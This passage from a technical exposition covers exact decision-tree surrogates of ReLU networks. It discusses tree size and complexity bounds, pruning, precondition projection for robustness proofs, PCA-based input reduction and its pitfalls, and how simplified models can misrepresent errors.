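ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) − …,

which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, and so on. With six neurons it has six straight pieces between x = 0 and x = 6. If we multiply the result by six and feed it into a second copy, each piece turns into a complete zigzag, which makes 36 pieces. Ten copies use 60 neurons and produce 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, pieces. No two of these pieces share an affine function, so any exact tree with affine leaves needs at least 60 million of them. Montúfar and colleagues used this kind of folding in 2014 to prove lower bounds on the number of linear regions. Training doesn't necessarily produce such functions, so the example shows what a network can do and not what a typical one does.

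There is probably no efficient way to find the size of a tree before building it. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting linear regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions they compare, even with one hidden layer. This means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient method. Their proof starts from a set of flat surfaces through the origin and builds a network with one neuron per surface, whose linear regions match the pieces into which the surfaces cut the space. Counting those pieces was already known to be #P-hard.

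Deciding whether the function of a ReLU network with two hidden layers has more than one affine piece is NP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere if no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Otherwise, the output is positive close to each satisfying assignment and zero elsewhere. A function with one affine piece is a tree with a single leaf, so an efficient test for whether a network's tree can be reduced to one leaf would solve every problem in NP efficiently. For networks with three or more hidden layers and n inputs, even estimating the number of pieces to within a factor of about 2ⁿ is NP-hard.

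Similar limits apply to comparing networks. Subtracting one tree from another takes time quadratic in the number of their regions, and that number can be exponential in the size of the networks. Deciding whether two networks with the same number of hidden layers compute the same function takes polynomial time with one hidden layer, but is coNP-complete with two or more, so an algorithm that is always fast for these deeper networks is very unlikely to exist.

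All of these are worst-case results, proved with purpose-built networks. A trained network may well have a tree of manageable size, but a developer generally has to build the tree to find out.

### Removing impossible paths

In practice, the main way to keep a tree small is to delete the paths that no input can take. For example, in ReLU(3 ReLU(x) + 2), the outer neuron receives more than 2 when the inner neuron is on (x > 0) and exactly 2 when it is off. The outer neuron is therefore always on, so two of the four paths are impossible and the tree only needs to test the inner neuron.

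For longer paths, a computer can do this check in polynomial time by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Here the inequalities are the path condition. The quantity to optimise doesn't matter because we only need to know whether a solution exists, so the solver can stop at the first one it finds.

If a path is impossible, every path that extends it is also impossible. Schlüter's procedure therefore works down from the root and deletes everything below an impossible branch without examining it. Deleting a branch two levels below the root removes a quarter of a balanced tree.

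Checking every branch separately would take 2n − 2 linear programs for a tree with n leaves. Schlüter roughly halves this by reusing solutions. When the solver finds that a path is possible, it returns a point that follows the path, and the procedure stores that point. The stored point falls on one side of the next test, which shows that side is possible, so only the other side needs a new linear program. The tree has n − 1 tests, and one extra program supplies the first point at the root, for a total of n programs.

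In the |x₁ − x₂| tree, suppose the stored point for the branch x₁ > x₂ is (1, 0). At this point x₂ − x₁ = −1, so the second neuron can be off, and the solver only has to check whether it can be on. Linear programming uses ≤ rather than <, so the solver accepts points on the line x₁ = x₂ and keeps a path that matters only on that line. Schlüter also gives a variant with one more variable that finds the largest ball that fits inside a region. If that ball's radius is zero, the region has no volume.

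This pruning can shrink a tree by many orders of magnitude. It is most useful after each layer, before the next layer multiplies the remaining leaves. But it can't remove leaves that some input reaches, and there may still be too many of those.

Some of the remaining branches exist only because of how the network arranges its calculation. For example, max(ReLU(x), ReLU(y)) and ReLU(max(x, y)) are the same function, but the first has five possible paths and the second has four. Schlüter knows of no general automatic way to find such simplifications.

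### Whether anyone can read the tree

Schlüter and colleagues claim that TADS are as accessible to people as decision trees, citing a survey that lists decision trees and linear models among the models people understand easily. But decision trees are easy to understand only when each test uses one named feature, such as "income above 40,000", and a test in an exact tree usually gives a weight to every input. For a digit classifier with 40 hidden neurons, a single path can contain 40 inequalities with 784 weights each, or 31,360 numbers, not counting the comparisons between classes. Monke and colleagues accept that trees of this kind may be too complex to understand. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, argue more generally that a complete explanation with thousands of steps is of little use to its reader.

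Woods and colleagues shorten the explanation by treating one input at a time. They take the inequalities for that input's on/off pattern and add those that make its predicted class score highest. Then they use linear programming to drop every inequality that the others already imply. The remaining inequalities exactly describe one region that contains the input and has the same predicted class throughout. Woods and colleagues expect many redundant inequalities mainly when there are few input variables, so the method probably helps least with images, where the inequalities are hardest to read.

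Another way to shrink the tree is to keep only the class at each leaf. Two neighbouring leaves almost never have the same affine function, but they often have the same class, and then a single leaf can replace both leaves and the test that separates them. In a preliminary evaluation, Schlüter found that these mergers rarely spread more than a few levels up from the bottom, but they still help because most of a binary tree's nodes are near the bottom. Schlüter and colleagues also suggest considering one class at a time, which they say typically gives much smaller trees. Both methods reduce the number of leaves, but the remaining tests are just as long.

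Monke and colleagues instead summarise the tree as feature importance, a score for how much each input contributes to the output. They compute these scores for a single decision, part of the input space or a whole dataset. For an image, the scores could be displayed as a picture, which is much easier to read than a list of inequalities. The scores leave out the boundaries between regions, though, so they can suggest which pixels an error depends on but not where in the input space the error begins or ends.

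Two-dimensional plots preserve the exact decision boundaries. If we fix all inputs but two, every test involves only those two variables, and each leaf becomes a straight-sided area that a program can draw and colour by class. Schlüter did this for 50 networks trained on invented loan data that was deliberately biased against women. The inputs were age, income and gender. He plotted the decisions over age and income, once for each gender, and the boundary between acceptance and rejection visibly differed between the two plots. All 50 networks rejected a 50-year-old woman with an income of $50,000 and accepted a man with the same age and income. Because gender took only two values, two plots were enough to cover all the inputs. With 784 inputs, a plot is still exact for the plane it shows, but errors just outside that plane do not appear in it.

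## What an exact tree proves when restricted to part of the input space

A tree for the whole input space is usually too large to build, but a developer looking for errors near one image only needs the tree to be correct in a small box around that image. Nolte and colleagues therefore choose a polyhedron of inputs, S, and remove the parts of the tree that apply only to inputs outside S. They call this precondition projection. The smaller tree can prove that S contains no errors, or describe all the errors it contains.

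### How precondition projection works

The restricted function matches the network on S and is undefined elsewhere:

f|S(x) = f(x) if x is in S, and ⊥ otherwise,

where ⊥ means "undefined". We first build a small tree that tests the inequalities defining S one after another. An input that fails a test goes to ⊥, and an input that passes them all comes out unchanged. We then compose this tree with the network's tree, which puts the network's tests below the tests for S. Finally, we delete every path that ends in ⊥ and every path that no input can take. Each test for S now has only one outcome left, so we can drop those tests too, provided that nobody uses the tree outside S.

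An ε-box is defined by two inequalities per coordinate, or 1,568 for an MNIST image. Restricting the tree to a small box makes it smaller because many neurons never change state there. As with the gap between two class scores, moving every pixel by up to ε changes a first-layer neuron's input by at most ε times the sum of its weights' absolute values. With the figures used earlier (784 weights of average absolute value 0.5 and ε = 0.01), this limit is 3.9. A neuron whose input is 5 for the original image therefore stays on throughout the box, and the tree doesn't need to test it.

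Imposing S before building the network's tree works best, because layer-by-layer pruning can then use it from the start. Woods and colleagues describe another way to avoid building the full tree, which starts from the linear region containing a known input and moves to neighbouring regions by switching the state of one neuron at a time.

Restricting the inputs to S leaves the worst case exponential in the tree's height h. Schlüter bounds the time needed to check a property on a polyhedron with q inequalities by 2^h times the time needed for a single path with q + h inequalities. The restriction increases q but doesn't reduce h in this bound. Any reduction in time comes from paths that no input in S can follow, and the number of such paths depends on the network and on S.

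### The robustness theorem

Let x be a correctly classified input, and let t be an exact tree that returns the network's class for every input. Nolte and colleagues proved that the network is ε-robust around x if and only if every path in t that is feasible within the ε-box around x ends in the class of x.

The tree and the network always agree, so if the network assigns some input in the box to another class, that input follows a feasible path to a wrong-class leaf. Conversely, if a wrong-class path is feasible, some input in the box passes all its tests, and the network gives that input the wrong class. Feasibility matters because an unpruned tree can have wrong-class leaves that no input reaches. When the network is robust, the leaves that remain after pruning all have the same class, and merging them reduces the tree to a single node.

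When the network is not robust, the inequalities along each path that ends in a wrong class define a flat-sided piece of the box. Together, these pieces contain every adversarial example in the box and no correctly classified input. The description may be long, because the tree can cut one connected error region into many pieces. A linear program can check whether two pieces touch and so belong to the same region.

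Linear programming also finds the nearest adversarial example. For a wrong-class path with conditions Ay ≤ c, we look for the point y and the smallest number r such that

Ay ≤ c and −r ≤ yᵢ − xᵢ ≤ r for every coordinate i.

The smallest r over all wrong-class paths is the distance to the nearest error. No closer error can exist outside the box, because any input closer to x would also be in the box. (If ties at the boundary go to the correct class, the point found may itself be classified correctly, with errors immediately beyond it.)

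We have to compare all the wrong-class paths because the first boundary found may not be the nearest. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) describes this problem for a method that starts from the linear region containing x. The distance to the decision boundary inside that region is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one, since the boundary may be closer in a neighbouring region. The distance to the region's nearest wall is a lower bound. The method crosses the nearest walls in turn until the two bounds meet, but it stops after five neighbouring regions, so its answer may remain a range. The method in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) checks every linear region that overlaps the box, so it is guaranteed to find the most damaging change. An exact tree gives the same guarantee because it also covers every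 linear region in the box.

### A worked example

The classifier from the previous section returns class 1 if |x₁ − x₂| is at least 0.5 and class 0 otherwise. At the point (0.2, 0.55) the difference is 0.35, so the class is 0. We want to know how far the two inputs can move before the class changes.

The tree first tests whether x₁ − x₂ > 0. For ε = 0.1, the box contains x₁ values from 0.1 to 0.3 and x₂ values from 0.45 to 0.65. The largest possible value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15, so no input in the box takes the "yes" branch, and we delete that branch. The remaining branch assigns class 1 if x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0.5 and class 0 otherwise.

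Inside a box of radius ε, x₂ − x₁ is largest when x₁ falls by ε and x₂ rises by ε, which gives 0.35 + 2ε. When ε is below 0.075, this is less than 0.5, so the class 1 path is impossible. The tree then reduces to the single leaf "class 0", and by the theorem the classifier is robust. At ε = 0.075, one corner of the box, (0.125, 0.625), reaches the boundary and gets class 1. The linear program finds this corner as the nearest adversarial example.

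At ε = 0.1 both leaves are feasible. The class 1 path requires

x₁ ≥ 0.1, x₂ ≤ 0.65 and x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0.5.

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners (0.1, 0.65), (0.15, 0.65) and (0.1, 0.6). Its two shorter sides are 0.05 long, so its area is 0.00125, which is 3.1% of the box's area of 0.04. The other 96.9% of the box contains no adversarial examples.

The triangle counts as an error only if the correct class is 0 everywhere in the box. If the task is to detect differences of at least 0.5, the classifier is right about every point in the triangle, and the mistake is the choice of ε. The tree cannot be used to determine which case applies.

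### Inputs outside S

A proof for S also holds for every smaller set inside S, but not necessarily for larger ones. In the example, the tree for ε = 0.07 has one leaf because the class is constant within that radius, but the class changes a little further out. An error found in S, however, is also an error in any set that contains S.

Even a large number of boxes around data points can miss inputs that matter. Suppose we prove that our classifier returns class 1 throughout boxes of radius 0.05 around (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Both proofs are correct, but the line between the two points crosses the whole class 0 strip. MNIST boxes with ε = 0.01 exclude even one-pixel shifts, so boxes around the 10,000 test images leave out nearly all other ways of writing those digits. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) points out that proofs around data points have the same weakness as ordinary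 testing, since both depend on how well the dataset represents the inputs the network will receive.

### Inputs in S that shouldn't count

A box can also include unrealistic inputs. Most of the images in an ε-box contain random speckle that a camera may never produce. With tabular data, a box over age and weekly working hours includes every combination of the two, however rare. The theorem applies equally to all these inputs, so failure on a single unrealistic one is enough to make the network "not robust".

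Large boxes have a more serious problem, because the true class can change inside them. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such changes around 100 MNIST test images. For each image, their automated attack found the closest match among images of other digits, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to guide changes within the box. They counted a change as successful if at least 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit. At ε = 0.3, the automated attack succeeded for 21% of the images and changes made by hand succeeded for 26%. At ε = 0.4, the success rates were 37% and 88%.

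They then tested a network with a formal guarantee that, for 87% of test images, its answer stays correct and constant throughout the box with ε = 0.4. The network agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by the automated attack and 12% of those altered by hand. It kept its answer constant, as guaranteed, but the correct answer had changed.

An exact tree would have the same problem. It would show a single leaf for these boxes, and if the network had changed its answer when the human labellers did, the tree would have listed those correct answers as adversarial examples. A better distance measure is unlikely to solve this, because Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always places an input closer to members of its own class than to members of other classes is as hard as the classification task.

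An ε of 0.4 is forty times the 0.01 used earlier for MNIST, which changes each pixel by at most two grey levels and won't turn a 3 into a 5. But the problem also occurs in smaller boxes and with images other than handwritten digits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people also failed to classify much of the adversarial data that fooled a CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, a record at the time. Some of the "errors" in these boxes are therefore images with no clear correct answer.

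### Slices can miss or exaggerate errors

A slice is a low-dimensional plane through the input space, and a tree restricted to a slice is much smaller. Nolte and colleagues use slices based on PCA directions, and Schlüter uses two-dimensional slices, as in his loan plots.

Finding no errors on a slice proves very little about the box around it, as with a search limited to the leading principal components. In the worked example, the line through (0.2, 0.55) in the direction (1, 1) never meets the triangle of errors, because both inputs change by the same amount and x₂ − x₁ stays at 0.35. The two lines through that point that change only one input also miss the triangle, because x₂ − x₁ reaches at most 0.45 inside the box. A developer who checked all three lines would therefore find none of the errors in the box.

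Other slices make errors look more common than they are. Along the direction (−1, 1), the error covers the last 12.5% of the line segment inside the box, but only 3.1% of the box's area.

In high dimensions, an error can fill a large share of a line through the box but almost none of the box's volume. Suppose a flat decision boundary crosses the box around an MNIST image, every pixel matters equally, and the class changes once the average pixel has moved half of its permitted distance in the harmful direction. On the line where all the pixels move together, the error fills a quarter of the part inside the box. When each pixel's change is chosen at random, the harmful and harmless changes almost cancel out. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent random numbers, then puts the error's share of the box's volume below 10⁻⁴². Random samples used to fit a surrogate would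 almost certainly all miss the error, although an attacker could find it easily.

Schlüter analyzed a network trained on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Changing the recorded sex changed the prediction for about 13% of the people in the test set. He then plotted slices through these people's data, varying two attributes at a time. In the worst slice, which varied age and weekly working hours, the prediction depended on sex over 72% of the area. That figure describes one person's slice, selected as the most extreme, and gives equal weight to common and rare combinations of age and hours, so it doesn't measure the share of the population or of all possible inputs affected.

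Schlüter's Fashion-MNIST slices have a similar bias, because he placed each one to pass through a known adversarial example. They can show how far an error extends from that example in two directions, but not how common errors are around ordinary images. Even a complete tree for the box wouldn't make that easy to measure, because computing a polyhedron's exact volume is intractable in many dimensions.

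### Choosing S

The choice of S determines what the surrogate explains. The definitions in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) require a global explanation to approximate the model on a region relevant to the task, such as the inputs on which people intend to use the model, and a local explanation to approximate it on a ball around one input.

For a question about one image, the ε-box is a reasonable start if ε is small enough that the correct class stays the same. The developer should also intersect the box with the range of valid pixel values. On MNIST, this halves the permitted range of every fully black or fully white pixel, and most pixels are black.

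For questions about a network's general behaviour, Schlüter recommends restricting the analysis to plausible inputs, because a search over all possible inputs will find images of pure noise that violate almost any requirement. In the census analysis, he used a box that kept each of the six numerical attributes within one standard deviation of its average. This is simple and keeps S a polyhedron, but the restriction is severe. If the attributes were independent and normally distributed, the box would contain only about 10% of people. It would still include combinations of attributes that nobody has.

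A more principled choice is the set of inputs whose probability density exceeds some threshold, but this set usually has curved sides, so it isn't a polyhedron. Abu Zaid and colleagues avoid this problem by using a flow model, a network that converts simple random numbers into realistic data and also works in reverse. They build it from piecewise affine layers so that the most typical inputs correspond to a diamond-shaped set of random numbers z, given by |z₁| + … + |zₙ| ≤ r. They then attach the classifier to the flow model's output and use a verifier to search the diamond.

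One experiment used a verifier to search for images that a classifier of MNIST digits, shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, labelled 7 or 8 with low confidence. The verifier returned noise when it could choose any greyscale image. When it was restricted to the most typical 1% of the digits that a flow model would generate, it returned images that looked like a 7 and an 8. A developer can learn far more from these about how the classifier will behave in use. But a proof on that restricted set would not cover the other 99% of the digits, and it would depend on the flow model's estimate of what is typical.

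An exact tree could in principle use the same method, since the flow model followed by the classifier is still piecewise affine. However, the diamond has 2¹⁰⁰ faces in 100 dimensions, far too many for a tree to test each one. A box-shaped set of random numbers would need only 200 inequalities, but Abu Zaid and colleagues had trouble fitting the data well with a box.

Research on regional explanations offers another way to choose S, by looking for parts of the input space where the model's behaviour is simple to describe. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, give the example

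f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄,

where x₂ is 1 or −1 equally often. Averaged over all inputs, x₁ seems to have no effect. But where x₂ = 1, raising x₁ by one adds 3 to the output, and where x₂ = −1 it subtracts 3. Their method splits the input space at x₂, because different ways of measuring a feature's influence disagree about x₁ over the whole space and agree within each half. A developer could build a separate tree for each half. The method minimises average disagreement, however, so a small error region might have too little influence to cause a split.

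*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) comes closer to what a developer needs for finding errors. Its method learns pairs of input and output regions for which, as estimated from samples, being in the input region is sufficient and necessary for getting an output in the output region. If linear inequalities define the input region, a developer can use it as S. The restricted tree then shows whether the region is sufficient, because any path that ends outside the output region is an exception that the samples missed.

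Another approach is to fix the requirement first and then look for the region. *LEVIS* (2024) searches for the largest set of inputs on which a network provably meets a given requirement. How large that set can be depends heavily on its shape. In the worked example, a square centered on (0.2, 0.55) can have a half-width of at most 0.075. But the rectangle with x₁ from 0.15 to 0.5 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.6 also contains the point, lies entirely in class 0, and has more than four times the area. The rectangle can be larger because it extends mostly toward higher x₁ and lower x₂ from the point.

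## What dimensionality reduction preserves and what it loses

An exact tree for a small box around an image can still be too large to compute, so Nolte and colleagues also reduce the number of input dimensions with PCA. They search for errors only along the leading components, insert PCA in front of an existing classifier, or train a smaller network on PCA codes. Only the search examines the developer's original network. The other two methods can prove robustness, but only for a changed network.

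### Searching along the leading components

Let p₁, …, pₖ be the first k components and x a correctly classified image. The search covers every image of the form

y = x + w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ

that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel. These images form a slice of the ε-box that passes through x. The limits on the pixels are linear inequalities in w₁, …, wₖ, so the slice can serve as the polyhedron S in precondition projection. The resulting tree has k inputs instead of 784.

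As with any slice, an error found here is a real adversarial example, but finding none doesn't rule out errors elsewhere in the box. How much the search misses depends on the angle between the slice and the decision boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and its nearest point is at a straight-line distance D from x. Let c be the length of the projection onto the components of a unit vector pointing from x to that point. The nearest error in the slice is then at distance D/c from x. If c is 0.1, that error is ten times as far away as the nearest error overall and may well lie outside the box. If c is zero, the slice never meets the boundary.

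PCA does not use the network, so there is no reason for c to be large. Nolte and colleagues therefore call the search a heuristic. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples among the leading components, so the search can succeed.

The slice must also pass through x. Decoding PCA codes into images instead gives a parallel plane through the average image. That plane contains the reconstruction of x, but usually not x. In the earlier two-dimensional example, x and its reconstruction were 0.8 apart. If the network fails on an input near the reconstruction, the error is real, but that input may be much further than ε from x. Nolte and colleagues describe the two planes as equivalent, which is only true when x equals its reconstruction.

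### Inserting PCA into the classifier

Write ρ for the function that turns an image into its code of k numbers, and θ for the function that reconstructs an image from a code. If ν is the original classifier, the projected classifier is

νᵣ(x) = ν(θ(ρ(x))).

Every image is reduced to a code c of k numbers before it reaches the network, so a change at right angles to all k components has no effect. A developer can therefore build the exact tree for ν(θ(c)), which takes only c as input. To apply a result about codes to images, we need to know how far the code can move when each pixel changes by at most ε.

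The i-th number in the code is the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's centred value times the matching entry of pᵢ. If pixel j changes by dⱼ, with |dⱼ| ≤ ε, then the i-th number changes by

|Σⱼ (pᵢ)ⱼ dⱼ| ≤ Σⱼ |(pᵢ)ⱼ| |dⱼ| ≤ ε‖pᵢ‖₁.

Here ‖pᵢ‖₁ is the l1 norm of pᵢ, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. No number in the code can move by more than ε times the largest l1 norm among the k components. This result, the neighbourhood lemma, uses the same calculation that limits how far a first-layer neuron's input can move inside an ε-box. The bound is the best possible in general, because changing every pixel by ε, with the same sign as its entry in pᵢ, moves the i-th number by exactly ε‖pᵢ‖₁.

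Each component has length one, so with n pixels its l1 norm is at most √n, which it reaches when all its entries have the same absolute value. For MNIST this limit is √784 = 28, and the largest l1 norm among the first six components is about 20. With ε = 0.01, each of the six numbers in the code can therefore change by at most about 0.2.

The robustness theorem follows directly. Let

δ = ε · maxᵢ ‖pᵢ‖₁,

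and suppose the projected classifier classifies x correctly. If ν(θ(c)) gives that same class for every code c within δ of ρ(x) in each coordinate, then νᵣ is ε-robust around x. To see why, suppose νᵣ gave another class to some image y within ε of x. By the lemma, the code of y would lie within δ of the code of x. But νᵣ(y) is just ν(θ(ρ(y))), so ν∘θ would give the wrong class to a code in the δ-box, which we assumed does not happen. (The published theorem leaves the factor ε out of its formula for δ, but the proof needs it.)

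The δ-box has two inequalities per component, or 12 for six components, compared with 1,568 for the pixel box. A proof in six dimensions covers every permitted change to all 784 pixels because PCA removes all other directions from the projected classifier's input, including any in which the original network was vulnerable.

### Errors in the code box

A proof that the δ-box contains no errors also rules out ε-adversarial examples, but an error in the δ-box need not be an ε-adversarial example. For example, suppose an image has two pixels and we keep both components, p₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and p₂ = (1, −1)/√2. Both have an l1 norm of √2, so ε = 0.1 gives δ ≈ 0.141. At one corner of the δ-box, both numbers in the code have risen by 0.141. Reaching that corner requires raising the first pixel by 0.2, twice the permitted change, and leaving the second unchanged.

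In code coordinates, the pixel box is a diamond that fills half the area of the δ-box. Errors in the other half require pixel changes larger than ε. When a code has more than one component, its numbers usually can't all reach their limits at once. This problem doesn't arise with a single component, because every code within δ then comes from some pixel change within ε.

The MNIST demonstration by Nolte and colleagues has this problem. They used a classifier that sees only two components and built its exact tree for a box of radius δ = 0.3 around the code of a correctly classified 9. The tree contained a region of errors, and they decoded a point from that region into an image that looks almost identical to the 9 but that the classifier labels 5. They then divided 0.3 by the l1 norm of 20 to get a corresponding ε of 0.015. That division is valid for proving robustness, but they applied it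 to a failure of robustness.

The l1 norm limits the average change. Moving each of the two numbers by at most 0.3 changes the decoded image by at most 2 × 0.3 × 20 / 784 ≈ 0.015 per pixel on average. However, ε limits the largest change, and some pixels may change by much more than the average. The classifier does make this error, but the calculation doesn't show that it occurs on an image whose pixels are all within 0.015 of the original.

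A further linear program could settle such cases. For each path in the reduced tree that ends in a wrong class, we look for an image y that satisfies

|yⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j, and whose code ρ(y) passes all the tests on the path.

Any such image is an ε-adversarial example for the projected classifier, and if no wrong-class path has one, the projected classifier is ε-robust. The test is therefore exact. Each linear program has 784 unknowns, but the tree still has only k inputs.

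### Retraining, and which network the proof is about

Inserting PCA into a finished network reduces its accuracy, because the network was trained on full images and now receives blurred ones. Nolte and colleagues recover part of the loss by retraining. The reconstruction θ and the network's first affine step are both affine, so we can replace them with a single affine layer that takes the k numbers in the code as input, and train it with the rest of the network. The proof of the theorem only uses properties of ρ, so it applies unchanged to the retrained network. Accuracy is still lower when k is small. With six components it was about 74%, compared with 91% for a network that takes all the pixels as input.

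Nolte and colleagues defend these changes by arguing that a neural network is the product of heuristic training and has no merit beyond its predictive accuracy, so nobody should mind replacing it with one that is about as accurate and easier to verify. That is reasonable for a developer who can still choose to deploy the changed network. It doesn't help someone who needs to find the faults of a network already in use, because two networks with the same accuracy can fail on different inputs.

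If the projected classifier misclassifies an image y, the original network gives the same wrong answer on the reconstruction of y. A developer can look at that reconstruction and judge whether a person would still recognise the digit. This correspondence doesn't hold for a retrained network, so its error regions show only where the retrained network itself fails.

### How PCA can hide every error

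The classifier from the earlier sections, which returns class 1 when |x₁ − x₂| is at least 0.5, shows how poor the choice of components can be. Suppose the data consist of three points in class 0, (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), and two in class 1, (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). The classifier classifies all five correctly.

The average of the data is (0.5, 0.5). The squared distances from the average add up to 1 along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and to 0.36 along (1, −1)/√2. The first principal component is therefore (1, 1)/√2, which accounts for 74% of the variation. We keep only this component.

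A search along this component from (0.2, 0.55) follows the same diagonal line that missed the triangle of errors in the previous section, so it finds no error however large we make ε.

With the projection inserted, the classifier always returns class 0. Reconstruction from one component replaces both inputs with their average, so (0.2, 0.8) becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the difference between the inputs is always zero. The projected classifier's exact tree is a single leaf. The theorem correctly certifies the classifier as ε-robust around every point of class 0, for every ε, but it is useless because it never detects class 1.

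Retraining improves the accuracy. The new classifier receives only the sum x₁ + x₂, which is 1 for three of the five points, including one from class 0. Its most accurate rule returns class 1 for sums near 1, say between 0.5 and 1.5, and classifies four of the five points correctly. Although this rule does not depend on the difference between the inputs, it is ε-robust around (0.2, 0.8) for every ε below 0.25, because the sum can change by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.2, the certified box contains (0.4, 0.6), which the original classifier puts in class 0.

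Keeping only the second component would have lost nothing, because the original classifier depends only on x₁ − x₂. PCA discards this component because the data vary less in that direction.

This lossless reduction generalises, because a ReLU network with m neurons in its first layer depends on its input only through m weighted sums. The networks in the MNIST case study have ten neurons per layer, so even one that took all 784 pixels as input would depend on only ten weighted sums of them. An exact tree can take those ten sums as its inputs and lose nothing, and the neighbourhood lemma then applies with the neurons' weights in place of the components. In networks this narrow, dimensions that the first layer ignores can't explain the size of the unreduced tree, which Nolte and colleagues attribute mainly to the 784 dimensions. The reduction doesn't help when the first layer is wide, as it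 is in most networks in use.

### Reductions inside a network

Researchers also apply similar methods to the numbers a network computes internally. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models simplified this way still behave like the originals on unfamiliar inputs. They studied small transformers, which process sequences of symbols. At each position, the attention mechanism compares a "query" vector with "key" vectors from the sequence and takes information mainly from the positions whose keys match best.

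The researchers collected the query and key vectors for 1,000 training sequences and found their main directions using singular value decomposition, the calculation that underlies PCA. They then projected all queries and keys onto the first few directions and left the rest of the model unchanged. The result resembles the projected classifier, except that the projection is in the middle of the network.

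One task was to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of brackets nested up to ten deep. The original two-layer models were perfect on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, and nearly perfect on sequences with new patterns. Simplified models with four dimensions left in the queries and keys matched nearly 100% of the original models' predictions on the familiar patterns but deviated considerably from them on the new ones.

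Friedman and colleagues also tested the models on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where the originals were right about 75% of the time. A version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12 on cases that the original got right. At shallower depths, the two made similar mistakes, often attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low. One of the leading directions encoded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. The researchers suggest that the simplified vectors keep coarse features like this one but lose finer ones needed for unfamiliar sequences.

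A developer who looked for errors in the simplified model would thus find many that the original doesn't make. Other simplifications can cause a developer to miss errors instead. When Friedman and colleagues made the models attend only to the single best match, the simplified models did slightly better than the originals on deeply nested sequences, so some of the originals' errors wouldn't have shown up in them. This simplification doesn't depend on any dataset, so choosing better data for the decomposition wouldn't solve the whole problem.

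The gap also appeared in larger models that predict the next character of code. The models were trained on Java functions, and their simplified versions agreed with them less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. There was no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting. The gap was largest when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. In one model, reducing one attention head to 16 dimensions lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for a language it was not trained on.

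None of these tests used adversarial examples, and the models were small. Attackers deliberately choose unusual inputs, so high agreement on ordinary data is weak evidence that a reduced model will make the same errors as the original on adversarial inputs.

A reduction can also lose one feature entirely while keeping another intact. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned one easy and one hard feature of its input. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly when the researchers kept only two principal components of its internal representation, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Measuring accuracy on the easy feature alone would not have revealed this loss.

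### Reducing the outputs instead

PCA can also reduce the dimension of a network's outputs. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies it to segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel of an image. For the street scenes in the CamVid dataset, a network computes 12 scores for each of 720 × 960 pixels, or about 8.3 million scores per image.

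Their method starts with 4,000 randomly perturbed versions of one image. It runs the network on each, reduces the output scores with PCA, and forms the convex hull of the resulting points (the smallest convex set that contains them). The surrogate is the original network followed by PCA and a step that moves any point outside the hull to the nearest point inside, so the set of its possible outputs is known in advance. The method then measures how much the surrogate differs from the original network on 8,000 new random perturbations, and widens that set by a margin based on the second-largest difference.

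With at least 99.7% confidence, the widened set contains the network's output for at least 99.9% of perturbations drawn from the same distribution. If the margin covered less than 99.9% of perturbations, we would expect at least eight of the 8,000 differences to exceed it. Only one does, which would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time.

PCA discards information here too, but the measured difference between surrogate and network includes this loss, so it enlarges the guaranteed set without making the guarantee false. This is an advantage over searching a few input components, which gives the developer no measure of what the search has missed. In a check on one CamVid image, about three of a million further random perturbations produced outputs outside the set. The observed scores covered about 53% of the guaranteed range, so the bounds were fairly loose.

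The guarantee covers random perturbations, but an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random. In the earlier example of a flat boundary crossing an MNIST box, this method would almost certainly have sampled no errors, and its guarantee would still have been true. Hashemi and colleagues suggest extending the method to worst-case distributions in future work.

The method is also a poor fit for explaining errors. It marks each pixel of the output as robust, non-robust or unknown, which shows where in the picture the labels may change, but not which perturbations change them. Because the surrogate contains the whole original network, it is no easier to interpret than that network. An earlier version of the method, in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, trained a small ReLU network as the surrogate. Hashemi and colleagues abandoned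 that version because the small network could match the original poorly and the method couldn't handle perturbations of many pixels.

### Learned codes

PCA can only find flat surfaces in the data, while an autoencoder can also find curved ones. An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses an input into a short code and a decoder that reconstructs the input from that code. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) describes a generative version whose decoder also learns to turn random codes into realistic new data.

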